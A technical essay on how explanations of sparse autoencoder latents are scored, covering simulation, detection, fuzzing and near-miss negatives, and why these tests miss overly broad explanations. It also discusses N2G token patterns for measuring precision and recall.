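These differences are small. For any one method, the middle half of the latents spans about 0.2 in fuzzing and detection scores, so the scores depend much more on the latent than on the method. Random and decile sampling give similar results, as expected, because every decile contains the same number of firings and a random sample will include roughly equal numbers from each. For the tuning latent, either method would show the explainer about 10 snippets on tuning and 30 others.

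The medians were similar, but there was a trade-off between the two errors. Explanations from top examples were more concise and better at excluding text on which the latent does not fire, but they tended to be too narrow and missed more of the text on which it does, especially in the lower deciles. Explanations from examples across the whole range covered more of the firings but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

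For one latent, using a broader sample of examples, including weaker ones, raised the explanation's detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Given only the top examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. With the broader sample, it described words for separation such as "buffer" and "cushion", together with "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The latent seems to respond partly to the spelling.

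For another latent, the broader sample led to a worse explanation. The explanation based on the top examples was about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89 in detection. With examples from the whole activation range, the explainer described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and the score was 0.54, barely above chance. The test snippets came from every decile, so the food explanation must have fitted many of the weak activations too, but the explainer failed to identify that pattern in the broader sample.

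The prompt may have contributed to the vague explanations, because it asks for one short explanation and forbids lists of alternatives. If the examples seem to have little in common, the easiest way to comply is to write something vague. Using more examples raised the median detection score only a little, from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60.

Paulo and colleagues point out that the drawback of writing explanations from top examples would not have appeared if they had also tested the explanations on top examples alone. But a test that gives every activation decile equal weight is also biased, because if a latent's weak activations are mostly noise, an explanation scores lower for failing to predict that noise.

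### Whether weak activations count

A latent's weak activations are often less closely related to the concept that its strong ones suggest. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a latent whose highest activations are about nuclear weapons and whose lower ones seem to be about international conflict in general. Another latent activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle, and more weakly on some other spacecraft and on the word "Enterprise" where it refers to an aircraft carrier rather than the shuttle of that name.

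Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic named one latent after the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. In Anthropic's own grading, the text at the latent's median activation was irrelevant to the bridge. A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that the name fits only a small share of the activations, which the critic estimated by eye from a graph to be less than 10%.

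The critic's objection matters more for some uses than for others. If one steers a model by setting a latent to several times its maximum value, as Templeton and colleagues did with the code-error latent, the top examples are a reasonable guide to the effect. But a system that shuts down whenever this latent fires would have many false alarms if most of the latent's weak activations have nothing to do with errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss some real errors.

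Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They did not expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful, and they saw that rounding small values to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. They also argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. A commenter on the blog post made a similar point and proposed weighting each activation by its size instead of counting them all equally.

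How well "tuning a string instrument" describes the invented latent depends heavily on how its firings are weighted. Tuning accounts for 25% of the firings, but for 400 of the total activation of 550, or 73%. If each activation is squared, the share is 96%. Squaring is sensible when the concern is reconstruction, since Gao and colleagues use a latent's mean squared activation to approximate how much it reduces the error.

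Weak activations may still matter even if they have little effect on reconstruction. The same commenter accepted that they matter somewhat, and worried that other computations in the model might rely on them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activation range accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. They tested their explanations on vision models and studied neurons, which usually fire much more often than SAE latents. This difference in frequency may explain much of the disagreement. If the tuning latent had 15,000 weak activations instead of 150, tuning would make up only 18% of the squared total.

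Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons why weak activations differ. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the latent may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones. In either case, a good explanation should mention the weaker activations. The explanation may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up more clearly at low values.

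Another possibility is interference between features whose directions overlap. Suppose a latent's encoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the direction of an unrelated feature. When that feature is present with strength 8, it adds 0.8 to the latent's input. If the encoder's bias is −0.5, the latent fires at 0.3 even though its own feature is absent. An explanation based on the latent's own concept would not predict this activation.

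Gao and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 Small that fires on the first token of a text, usually with a value between 14.6 and 14.8. It also fires at much lower values on later tokens, in no pattern they could interpret, and they conjecture that these low values are interference with the direction for the first position. The latent is active on about 30% of tokens, but only one token in 64 is in the first position, so roughly 95% of its activations are on later tokens. The explanation "the first token" would therefore have very low recall, even though it may describe exactly what the latent represents.

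This is probably true of only some latents. The weaker firings of the "buffer" latent, for example, follow a pattern that a better explanation can capture, so they don't look like interference. The practical solution is to state the range of activations that an explanation is meant to cover. The critic similarly suggested treating a latent as active only above about half its maximum. But a threshold changes which explanation is best. With a threshold of 4, the tuning latent fires on 50 texts, all about tuning, and the precision of "adjusting a device until it works properly" drops from 86% to 23%.

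### What width and TopK change

The risk of an overly broad explanation grows as latents get narrower. Suppose that in a wider dictionary the tuning latent splits, and one of the new latents fires only on violins. Every explanation that fitted the old latent's top examples also fits the new one's, including "tuning a string instrument", which was not too broad before but is now. The explainer may specify violins, since all the examples are about them, but a broader explanation would also fit.

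The risk of missing weaker firings depends partly on how many there are. With 32 active latents per token, the average latent in a dictionary of 32,768 fires about 9,800 times in 10 million tokens, so the top 40 examples show only a tiny fraction of its firings. In a dictionary of 16.8 million latents, the average latent fires only 19 times in the same sample, so the explainer can see every firing. But 19 examples from one corpus are little evidence, and, as with BERT, another corpus might contain quite different ones.

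TopK selection suppresses weak activations more directly, because it keeps only the largest activations and usually drops small values caused by interference. Gao and colleagues report that this makes randomly chosen activations more consistent in meaning, and they found evidence of fewer spurious firings than in ReLU SAEs. Most latents in their GPT-2 Small SAEs seemed interpretable even on random activations.

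Some weak activations remain in TopK SAEs, however. The first-token latent came from one, and Gao and colleagues say that a large fraction of random activations, particularly in GPT-4, still had no single clear meaning. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also found that weaker activations were harder to interpret in TopK SAEs with $k = 32$, though they could still be interpreted better than chance.

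TopK does not help in the same way with explanations that are too broad. If it removed all 150 weak firings of the tuning latent, the recall of "tuning a string instrument" would rise from 25% to 100%, and its precision would stay at 96%. The recall of "string instruments" would also rise to 100%, but its precision would stay at 5%.

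## Why common tests miss explanations that are too broad

A test can show that "string instruments" is too broad an explanation for the tuning latent only if it includes text about string instruments on which the latent doesn't fire. In that invented corpus, 950 snippets in a million are like this. The standard tests choose most of their negatives (texts on which the latent doesn't fire) at random, so a test with 100 negatives would usually include none of these snippets.

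### Simulation

For several years the usual test was simulation, in which a scorer uses an explanation to predict the activation on every token of a passage. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAE latents.

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the latent's activation on every token, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
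2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and have GPT-4 write an explanation from five of them.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random, and have it predict the activation on each of the 640 tokens.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

This mixture of fragments is called top-and-random sampling. It includes top fragments because 640 tokens of random text would rarely strongly activate any but the most common latents. But this also means that half of the test resembles the examples GPT-4 used to write the explanation.

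While working with Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao found the unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "can't". They also credit him with first noticing that explanations were too broad. If the unit's explanation is "the word *stop*", the scorer correctly predicts a high value on "stop" in every top fragment. It makes a mistake only if some fragment contains "stop" in another context. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind much of Paulo and colleagues' work, pointed out that a scorer could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

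Cunningham and colleagues' procedure makes such a mistake even less likely. They required the latent's activation to vary within each random fragment, so the latent fired somewhere in all ten fragments. This excluded any passage on which the latent never fires, such as one about a bus stop.

A high simulation score is therefore mainly evidence about strong activations. OpenAI's announcement of the work, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, describes explanations that score at least 0.8 as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had such explanations. Huang and colleagues checked whether neurons fired on all the texts that these explanations pick out and on no others, and found high error rates even for the most confident explanations.

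### Detection, fuzzing, embedding and surprisal

Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 snippets each would cost at least $3,600 with Llama 70B as the scorer. They propose several cheaper tests that use the explanation as a binary classifier.

In detection, the scorer reads an explanation and judges whether each of five shuffled snippets activates the latent. The score is the share of correct judgments. If the explanation for a "don't stop" latent is "the word *stop*", the scorer accepts every snippet that activates the latent and rejects any random snippet without the word, so the explanation can score well even though it is too broad.

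In fuzzing, the scorer checks whether the right tokens in a snippet are marked. EleutherAI used 70 snippets on which the latent fires, marking the firing tokens in 50 of them and randomly chosen non-firing tokens in the other 20. For the "don't stop" latent, a wrongly marked snippet might be "please don't stop" with "please" marked. A scorer given only the explanation "the word *stop*" can reject this snippet as easily as one given the correct explanation. Adding more snippets would hardly help, because they would all come from text on which the latent fires.

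Wrong marks can be easy to spot for other latents too. Paulo and colleagues describe one that fires on URLs with query parameters. Its explanation scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation, where the scorer had to work out which parts of each URL activate the latent. In fuzzing, the marked text was usually either a link or obviously not one. In EleutherAI's own runs, however, the scorer did very poorly on wrongly marked snippets, perhaps because the task was too hard for it.

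Embedding scoring uses a model with 400 million parameters, rather than a chat model, to turn the explanation and each snippet into vectors. It then ranks the snippets by their cosine similarity to the explanation. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random activating snippet ranks above a random non-activating one. Embedding scoring is the cheapest of the tests, at about $50 for 100,000 latents.

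Surprisal scoring also produces an AUROC, but it ranks each snippet $x$ by how much the explanation $z$ helps a language model predict it:

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

Here $z_0$ is a fixed placeholder, "Various unrelated sentences". The explanation "the word 'stop'" makes "don't stop" more predictable, but not a random snippet about cricket. It would also make a snippet about a bus stop more predictable, and that snippet might rank too high if the test contained one.

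Detection catches some explanations that are too broad. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one latent as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The explanation scored 0.90 in fuzzing, where the scorer correctly accepted marks on words such as "is", but only 0.43 in detection, because linking verbs are so common that it fitted many random snippets. But an explanation can be far too broad for its latent and still fit almost no random text.

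Agreement between the tests is not very reassuring either. Among Paulo and colleagues' tests, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with simulation, at 0.75, but simulation is also poor at catching broad explanations. They write that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes non-activating text. In an appendix, however, they caution that randomly chosen non-activating text can't establish whether a latent fires on a token in general or only in a particular context, because such text is unlikely to contain the token.

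### From a balanced test to natural text

Let $\pi$ be the share of texts on which the latent fires, $r$ the explanation's recall, and $f$ its false-positive rate, which is the share of non-activating texts that fit the explanation. Among $N$ texts, the latent fires on $\pi N$, and the explanation fits $\pi r N$ of those. It also fits $(1-\pi) f N$ of the texts on which the latent doesn't fire. The explanation's precision is therefore

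$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

A test with separate samples of activating and non-activating text can estimate $r$ and $f$, but the tester chooses how large each sample is. With 100 snippets of each kind, $\pi$ is 0.5 in the test however rarely the latent fires in natural text. Take an explanation with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, which would get 94% of the answers right in such a test:

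| Share of texts on which the latent fires | Precision |
|---|---:|
| 0.5 (balanced test) | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0005 |

In the bottom row, the latent fires on only about one in 2,200 of the texts that fit the explanation. At this latent's firing frequency, a precision of 0.5 would require a false-positive rate of about nine in a million. A test with 100 negatives is far too small to measure a rate that low. Even if the true false-positive rate is 0.02, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 negatives fits the explanation.

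The calculation can also understate an explanation's precision, because in practice $f$ includes the scorer's own mistakes. If a scorer misreads one random snippet in 50 as a match, even a perfect explanation will appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.02. A precision of 0.0005 would then partly reflect the scorer's errors, and a more careful scorer might achieve much higher precision with the same explanation.

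### "Stop" in random text

The "don't stop" latent shows how little a broad explanation can lower the score in a balanced test. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is "stop", that the latent fires on a tenth of those tokens and no others, and that the scorer makes no mistakes. The explanation "the word *stop*" then has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%.

The word "stop" appears in about 0.32% of all 32-token snippets and in about 0.29% of those on which the latent doesn't fire. If 100 of the latter are drawn at random as negatives, there is a 75% chance that none contains the word. The broader explanation then gets a perfect detection score, the same as "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*". If one negative contains the word, the broader explanation's score falls by half a percentage point.

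Now let the latent become ten times narrower, as might happen in a larger dictionary, while the explanation stays the same:

| Share of "stop" tokens on which the latent fires | Precision | Random negatives containing "stop" | Expected detection score | F1 in natural text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 100% | 0% | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| One in 10 | 10% | 0.29% | 0.9986 | 0.18 |
| One in 100 | 1% | 0.32% | 0.9984 | 0.02 |

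Precision falls tenfold between the last two rows, but the detection score falls by only 0.0002. Very few random snippets contain "stop", so the score barely depends on whether the latent fires on a tenth or a hundredth of those that do.

The arithmetic supports one part of Gao and colleagues' warning about sparser latents. If latents become narrower but their explanations don't, a test with random negatives will barely detect the mismatch. Paulo and colleagues found higher scores for SAEs with more latents. The explanations for these larger SAEs may have been better, but the scores can't rule out that many were less precise.

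### Changing the sample and the labels

When Cunningham and colleagues ran the simulation on random fragments alone, without the top-activating ones, scores were well below those for top and random fragments combined. Bills and colleagues had found the same for neurons. The SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives, such as principal components, especially in early layers.

The comparison shows that including the top fragments raises the score considerably. The lower score without them could have causes other than overly broad explanations. Random fragments mostly contain weak activations, which an explanation written from strong ones may miss. Sample size could also contribute. Cunningham and colleagues expected small random samples to underestimate the true correlation because so much of it depends on a few large values.

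A more direct check is to make an explanation worse on purpose and see whether its score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues did this for 18 metrics. For each unit, they took the best available concept and the list of inputs that contain it. The missing labels test removed a random half of the inputs from the list, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test added random inputs until the list was twice as long, to imitate one that is too broad. A metric passed a test if the score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units. It had to meet this threshold both on real units in vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

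The results for real units were:

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% |

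Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating inputs and the accuracy on non-activating inputs. When a detection test has equal numbers of both, its score equals balanced accuracy. Embedding and surprisal scores are AUROCs. Detection, embedding and surprisal tests therefore use metrics that often do not change when an explanation becomes too broad. Simulation with top-and-random sampling has the same weakness.

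Oikarinen and colleagues tested real neurons and linear probes rather than SAE latents, but their simulations suggest that common tests are worse at catching overly broad explanations of latents, because latents fire so rarely. An explanation can start with a perfect list of the inputs on which a unit fires and become too broad when the list is doubled with inputs on which it doesn't. If the unit fires on a share $\gamma$ of all inputs, this gives the explanation a false-positive rate of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and balanced accuracy falls by half of that. For a unit that fires on one input in 100, the fall is 0.005. For one that fires on one in 1,000, it is 0.0005, which is too small to count. F1, by contrast, falls from 1 to 0.67 however often the unit fires.

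Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the random additions with real broader categories. These categories better reflect how real explanations can be too broad. For example, explaining a concept of pets as "animal" adds bears and monkeys rather than arbitrary pictures.

Even a good metric can miss explanations that are too broad if the sample is unsuitable. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample but fails the extra labels test on a top-and-random one. In a balanced detection test, the F1 score of "the word *stop*" would be 0.9986, although it is 0.18 in natural text. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared metrics on units whose correct explanation they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They measured how reliably each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores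 about 0. Correlation averaged 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

### Near-miss negatives

The obvious remedy is to choose negatives that closely resemble the activating texts. The detection prompt by Paulo and colleagues includes both an easy negative and a hard one. Its sample explanation is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The easy negative is about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is unrelated to football. The hard one is about a defensive end, so the scorer must notice the word "tight" in the explanation to reject it.

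The SAE itself can help find near misses. If a latent has split in a larger dictionary, the latents with the most similar decoder directions probably fire on related text. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but left the results in an appendix because its method didn't properly account for latents that fire together. A snippet that activates two latents isn't a negative example for either.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by keeping only texts on which the neighbouring latent fired and the tested one didn't. Their paper is mainly about how a few extremely large activations distort the training and evaluation of SAEs, but they also scored the same explanations against two sets of negatives. They did this with 100 random latents from each SAE, covering eight language models. They used Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small as explainer and scorer,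 then swapped their roles.

The AUROC for the standard SAEs ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 with random negatives and from 0.64 to 0.71 with near misses. Averaged over the eight models, it fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when Qwen wrote the explanations and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral did. Since guessing scores 0.5, the margin above chance shrank by roughly a third.

Some differences between SAEs also disappeared. With Qwen as the explainer, explanations of Gemma-2-9B latents scored 0.83 against random negatives and those of GPT-2 latents scored 0.75, but both scored 0.68 against near misses. Someone who used only random negatives would have concluded that the Gemma-2-9B explanations were much better, even though both sets were equally bad at separating a latent from its neighbours. These SAEs were small, with four latents for every dimension of the activations (8,192 for Pythia-1.4B). In an SAE with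 millions of latents, neighbours may be even more similar and the scores may drop further.

Searching the corpus is another way to find near misses. EleutherAI suggested using text embeddings for this but had not tried it. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, embedding every 32-token snippet in a 10-million-token corpus would cost less than two dollars, and the same embeddings could be used for every latent. Showing the scorer 50 retrieved snippets per latent would add about $2,900 per million latents.

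Embedding search works better for topics than for grammar. One latent in Paulo and colleagues' study fires on "plus" in sentences such as "plus installation and construction costs". Its explanation, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 in simulation but only 0.43 with embeddings, because a sentence containing "plus" doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions. A search based on that description would miss many sentences that fit it but don't activate the latent. For an explanation such as "the word *stop*", a plain text search would work better than embeddings or neighbouring latents.

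A low score on near misses can come from the latent rather than the explanation. In Chanin and colleagues' study, the latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short" because another latent absorbs that case. This makes "short" an ideal near-miss negative for the explanation "starts with S", which loses a point because of a gap that SAE training created.

### Reweighting and larger samples

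Using near misses as negative examples reveals when an explanation is too broad, but the raw score doesn't measure by how much. If every negative example contains "stop", the explanation "the word *stop*" gets half of the answers right in a balanced test, whether the latent fires on half of all "stop" tokens or on one in 100. The score is the same because this test, like the one it replaces, doesn't mix examples in the proportions found in natural text.

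Oikarinen and colleagues note that oversampling is harmless if one corrects for it afterwards. The tester divides the non-activating text into groups, measures the false-positive rate $f_s$ in each, and weights it by the group's share $w_s$ of natural non-activating text:

$$f = \sum_s w_s f_s$$

Suppose a test of the "don't stop" latent uses 100 activating snippets, 50 non-activating snippets that contain "stop" and 50 that don't. The scorer accepts all 100 activating snippets, wrongly accepts the 50 non-activating ones with "stop", and rejects the rest. Precision on this sample is 100/150, or 67%. But only 0.29% of all non-activating snippets contain "stop", so the weighted false-positive rate is also 0.29%. The latent fires on 0.032% of snippets, and calculating precision from these two rates gives the correct value of 10%.

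The correction requires knowing how common each kind of negative is. A text search can count snippets that contain "stop", but snippets about reluctant agreement, for example, may be hard to count. The correction is also very sensitive to errors on ordinary text, which gets nearly all the weight. If the scorer wrongly accepts one ordinary snippet in 1,000, the estimate falls from 10% to 8%, and a test with 50 ordinary negatives is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

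Using more random negatives avoids the need for weights, but it is an expensive way to find rare text. A test would need about 3,500 random negatives to include, on average, ten that contain "stop". At Paulo and colleagues' prices, detection on that many snippets would cost 20 cents per latent, or about $200,000 for a million latents. If the word in the explanation were 100 times rarer, the test would need about 350,000 negatives for each latent, more than there are snippets in a 10-million-token corpus.

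Precision depends only on the texts that fit the explanation, so it is more efficient to sample only those. In 100 random occurrences of "stop", the latent would fire on about ten, giving an estimated precision of 10%, give or take three percentage points. This doesn't require a scorer, because the SAE's activations show whether the latent fired on each occurrence.

Most explanations in English can't be turned into a search query that finds exactly the texts that fit, so a language model would have to read the corpus to find them or write new ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and combining it with human judgements of recall, though generated text may not resemble the natural text in which the latent fires. Gao and colleagues judged precision "extremely expensive" to evaluate with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used explanations made of token patterns,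 which a program can match against text without a language model.

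## Measuring precision and recall with token patterns

Token patterns can replace English explanations and take less compute to evaluate, because a program can find every match in a corpus and check whether the latent fires there. Gao and colleagues produced their patterns with an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), which Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had developed for neurons in *Neuron to Graph*. The original method took 48 hours on a single graphics card to process all 18,432 neurons of a small six-layer model, or about nine seconds per neuron.

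### Building a pattern

Gao and colleagues' version works as follows.

1. Take a random sample of up to 16 tokens on which the latent fires, each with the text before it. Set aside another 16 for measuring recall.
2. For each example, find the shortest suffix (the firing token plus as little of the preceding text as possible) that keeps at least half of the original activation.
3. Replace the tokens of the suffix with a padding token, one position at a time. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which matches any single token.
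4. Insert a padding token at the beginning. If this matters, the pattern depends on its absolute position in the text.
5. Store the patterns in a trie, a tree that holds each pattern backwards from the firing token.

To predict whether the latent fires on a new token, the program starts at that token and follows the tree back through the preceding text. If it reaches the end of a stored pattern, it predicts that the latent fires.

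Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent fires on "stop" in "The crowd shouted don't stop" and "Some people can't ever stop". Treating each word as one token and requiring half of the original activation throughout, the method would run like this:

| Text given to the model | Activation on "stop" | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| The crowd shouted don't stop | 8 | Starting point |
| stop | 1 | Too short |
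| don't stop | 7 | Shortest suffix |
| (padding) stop | 1 | "don't" is necessary |
| (padding) don't stop | 7 | Position doesn't matter |
| Some people can't ever stop | 6 | Starting point |
| ever stop | 1 | Too short |
| can't ever stop | 5 | Shortest suffix |
| can't (padding) stop | 4 | "ever" becomes a wildcard |
| (padding) ever stop | 1 | "can't" is necessary |

The patterns are "don't stop" and "can't \* stop", where the asterisk matches any single token. Suppose they match 50 places in a corpus and the latent fires on 45 of them, so precision is 90%. The five errors might be sentences like "If you can't, stop", where the asterisk matches the comma. If 12 of the 16 firings set aside earlier match a pattern, recall is 75%. The patterns would miss "won't stop", and also "can't seem to stop", because it has two tokens where the asterisk allows only one.

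N2G doesn't propose "stop" alone as the pattern, because the activation fell from 8 to 1 when it tested that word by itself. An explainer that only reads activating examples can't run this check. But N2G doesn't test for context that would switch a latent off. If another latent fires on "stop" except in "bus stop", N2G would shorten "please stop" to "stop", which is too broad because it also matches "bus stop".

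### Between a word list and a quotation

Foote and colleagues compared N2G with two simpler methods. Token lookup predicts a firing on any token that activated the neuron in the examples, whatever the context, much like the explanation "the word *stop*". N-gram lookup also requires the same five preceding tokens, so it comes close to quoting the examples. The averages for the first and last layers were:

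| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N2G | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Token lookup | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| N-gram lookup | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

N-gram lookup would rank first if precision were the only measure, even though it misses most of the neurons' activations. N2G had the best F1 score in both layers, but it scored only 0.37 in the last layer, where neurons respond to more abstract concepts and depend on more context.

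These figures probably overstate precision on ordinary text. Foote and colleagues took the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, built the patterns from ten of them and tested them on the other ten. This test doesn't count false matches in passages where the neuron never fires. Gao and colleagues instead drew their examples at random from all of a latent's firings.

### Results on GPT-2 Small

Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents in total and fewer active per token were generally the easiest to explain with N2G. A pattern that matches tokens at random has a precision equal to the latent's firing frequency, which on average falls as the number of latents grows. Chance alone would therefore give wider SAEs lower precision, so low base rates can't account for their advantage.

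The scores vary widely between latents. Gao and colleagues present two latents as examples. One had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and its test snippets contain words such as "pranks", "Prankster" and "Puns". The other had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, and its snippets contain many dates, times and long numbers. A recall of 0.56 measured on 16 firings has a standard error of about 0.12, so averages over many latents are more informative than any single score.

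TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs with the same width and a similar L0, and more than 0.9 times the precision. One would expect this if TopK removes spurious weak activations. Without them, fewer firings fall outside the patterns, so recall rises. Precision can drop a little because the latent no longer fires weakly in some places that match the patterns.

An SAE with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active per token, was easy to explain because its latents fire on so many tokens. The average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, and many fire far more often. If a latent fires on 80% of tokens, a pattern that fits every token has 100% recall and 80% precision, although it describes nothing. Gao and colleagues found the latents of such dense SAEs noticeably less interpretable. They see this mismatch as a flaw in any measure based only on whether a latent fires, not how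 strongly.

### Why narrower latents score better

These results can be reconciled with Gao and colleagues' own warning that overly broad explanations become a more severe problem as latents get narrower. The warning is about English explanations, and a narrower latent can be easier to describe with token patterns but also easier to describe too broadly in English.

Suppose that a latent fires on 40 equally common phrases, all of them ways of encouraging someone to continue. In a wider dictionary it splits into ten latents, each of which fires on four of the phrases. N2G sees 16 random firings and learns only the phrases that occur among them, while the English explanation remains "encouragement to continue":

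| | One latent with 40 phrases | Each of ten latents with 4 phrases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected recall of the N2G patterns | 33% | 99% |
| Precision of the English explanation | 100% | 10% |

N2G adapts to each latent because it tests the latent directly. An English explanation gets narrower only if the explainer detects that the other 36 phrases are missing from its examples.

The example also shows why a higher N2G score doesn't mean the wider dictionary has better latents. The four phrases might have nothing in common that the other 36 lack, and a latent for a single arbitrary phrase would get a perfect score. Narrowness raises the N2G score whether it comes from a useful distinction or from an artefact such as absorption.

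Gao and colleagues had little direct evidence for the warning. They scored English explanations of 400 random latents from each of their GPT-2 Small SAEs, but found it hard to see any trend with width or L0. The scores come from simulation, which is poor at catching overly broad explanations.

### What n-grams can't express

N2G works best for latents tied to a few fixed phrases. To see how many latents are like this, Gao and colleagues calculated an effective number of tokens, which equals 100 for a latent that is equally active on 100 different vocabulary tokens. This number was always below 100 in one group, which contained about a quarter of the latents they examined, and went as high as 1,000 in the rest. Sixteen examples can contain at most 16 different firing tokens, so if a latent is equally active on 100 tokens, patterns that each end in a specific token can't have recall above 16%.

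One latent found by Gao and colleagues responds to ratification in several languages, including the English "ratified", the Danish "ratificere" and the French "ratifient". Three English words describe it well, but N2G needs a separate pattern for every form in every language. Gao and colleagues found more latents of this kind in GPT-4, whereas the N2G results are for GPT-2 Small. Even in GPT-2 Small, patterns worked less well in late layers than in early ones.

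Foote and colleagues' original method partly addressed this problem by using DistilBERT, a small language model, to suggest substitutes for the important context tokens. It kept the substitutes that preserved more than half of the neuron's activation. This can extend a pattern from "don't stop" to "won't stop", but it won't find other tokens on which the neuron fires.

Some conditions aren't lists of phrases. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived rules for SAE latents from the weights of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. One latent fires on "then" if "If" appeared anywhere earlier. N2G would need a different pattern for each distance between the two words, since a wildcard stands for exactly one token. Other latents depend on how often something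 occurs, or on its absence. In one of the paper's illustrations, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes the output "English", unless the city is Montreal.

For a latent with such an exception, the description "a Canadian city followed by *speaks*" is too broad, but no activating example will show this. Friedman and colleagues found rules of this type for over a quarter of first-layer latents. But their test would rarely catch an omitted exception, because it compared each latent's 100 strongest examples with 100 random examples on which the latent was inactive.

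### Between patterns and English

Gao and colleagues hoped for explanations that are more expressive than n-grams but still take little compute to test. As a compromise, *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) proposes a small formal language that can specify an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category. For example, it can combine a category with an exact string to match a time followed by "p.m." It can also restrict a match to a context such as politics.

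They tested precision by having GPT-4o-mini write texts that fit a description and comparing the latent's activations on these with its activations on random texts. Their score, clarity, is an AUROC rescaled so that chance is 0. If the latent never fires on the random texts, clarity is the share of the written texts on which it fires. Generating the texts avoids searching a corpus for rare matches, but a model asked for examples may write typical ones and miss the cases where a description is too broad.

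On SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, semantic regexes scored about as well on clarity as English explanations, so the formal language alone didn't make descriptions more precise. It did make them shorter. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the English methods. Some were still too broad. The description of a latent for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift was just the category "musician", which also covers the word "guitarist". Testing a category still requires a language model, so only the exact strings can be checked with as little compute as n-grams.

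*Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) uses ordinary regular expressions, so the test takes little compute. A language model writes candidate expressions for families of SAE latents, then revises them based on how well they match the activations. The instructions forbid English content words and topical vocabulary, so the expressions can capture digits, brackets or capital letters but not a subject such as ratification.

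*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) keeps English explanations and changes only the score, using F1 instead of accuracy. Low precision would still go undetected if the sample contained no near misses.

### Running the model on its explanations

Precision and recall count every firing equally, regardless of how much it affects the model's output. Gao and colleagues' second test measures how errors in the explanations affect the model's predictions. They used the N2G patterns to predict every latent's activation, passed the predicted activations through the SAE's decoder, and ran GPT-2 Small with the result in place of the original activations. Worse explanations should raise the model's loss more.

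Each pattern has a stored value $s$, which they rescaled to match the true activation $a$ as closely as possible. The mean squared error after multiplying by a factor $c$ is

$$E[(a-cs)^2] = E[a^2] - 2c\,E[sa] + c^2E[s^2],$$

which is smallest at

$$c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}.$$

To see how this accounts for both kinds of error, suppose that the latent always fires with strength $h$ and that $s$ is 1 where the explanation fits and 0 elsewhere. Then $c$ is $h$ times the precision, and the predictions remove a share of the squared activation equal to

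$$\frac{E[sa]^2}{E[s^2]\,E[a^2]} = \text{precision} \times \text{recall}.$$

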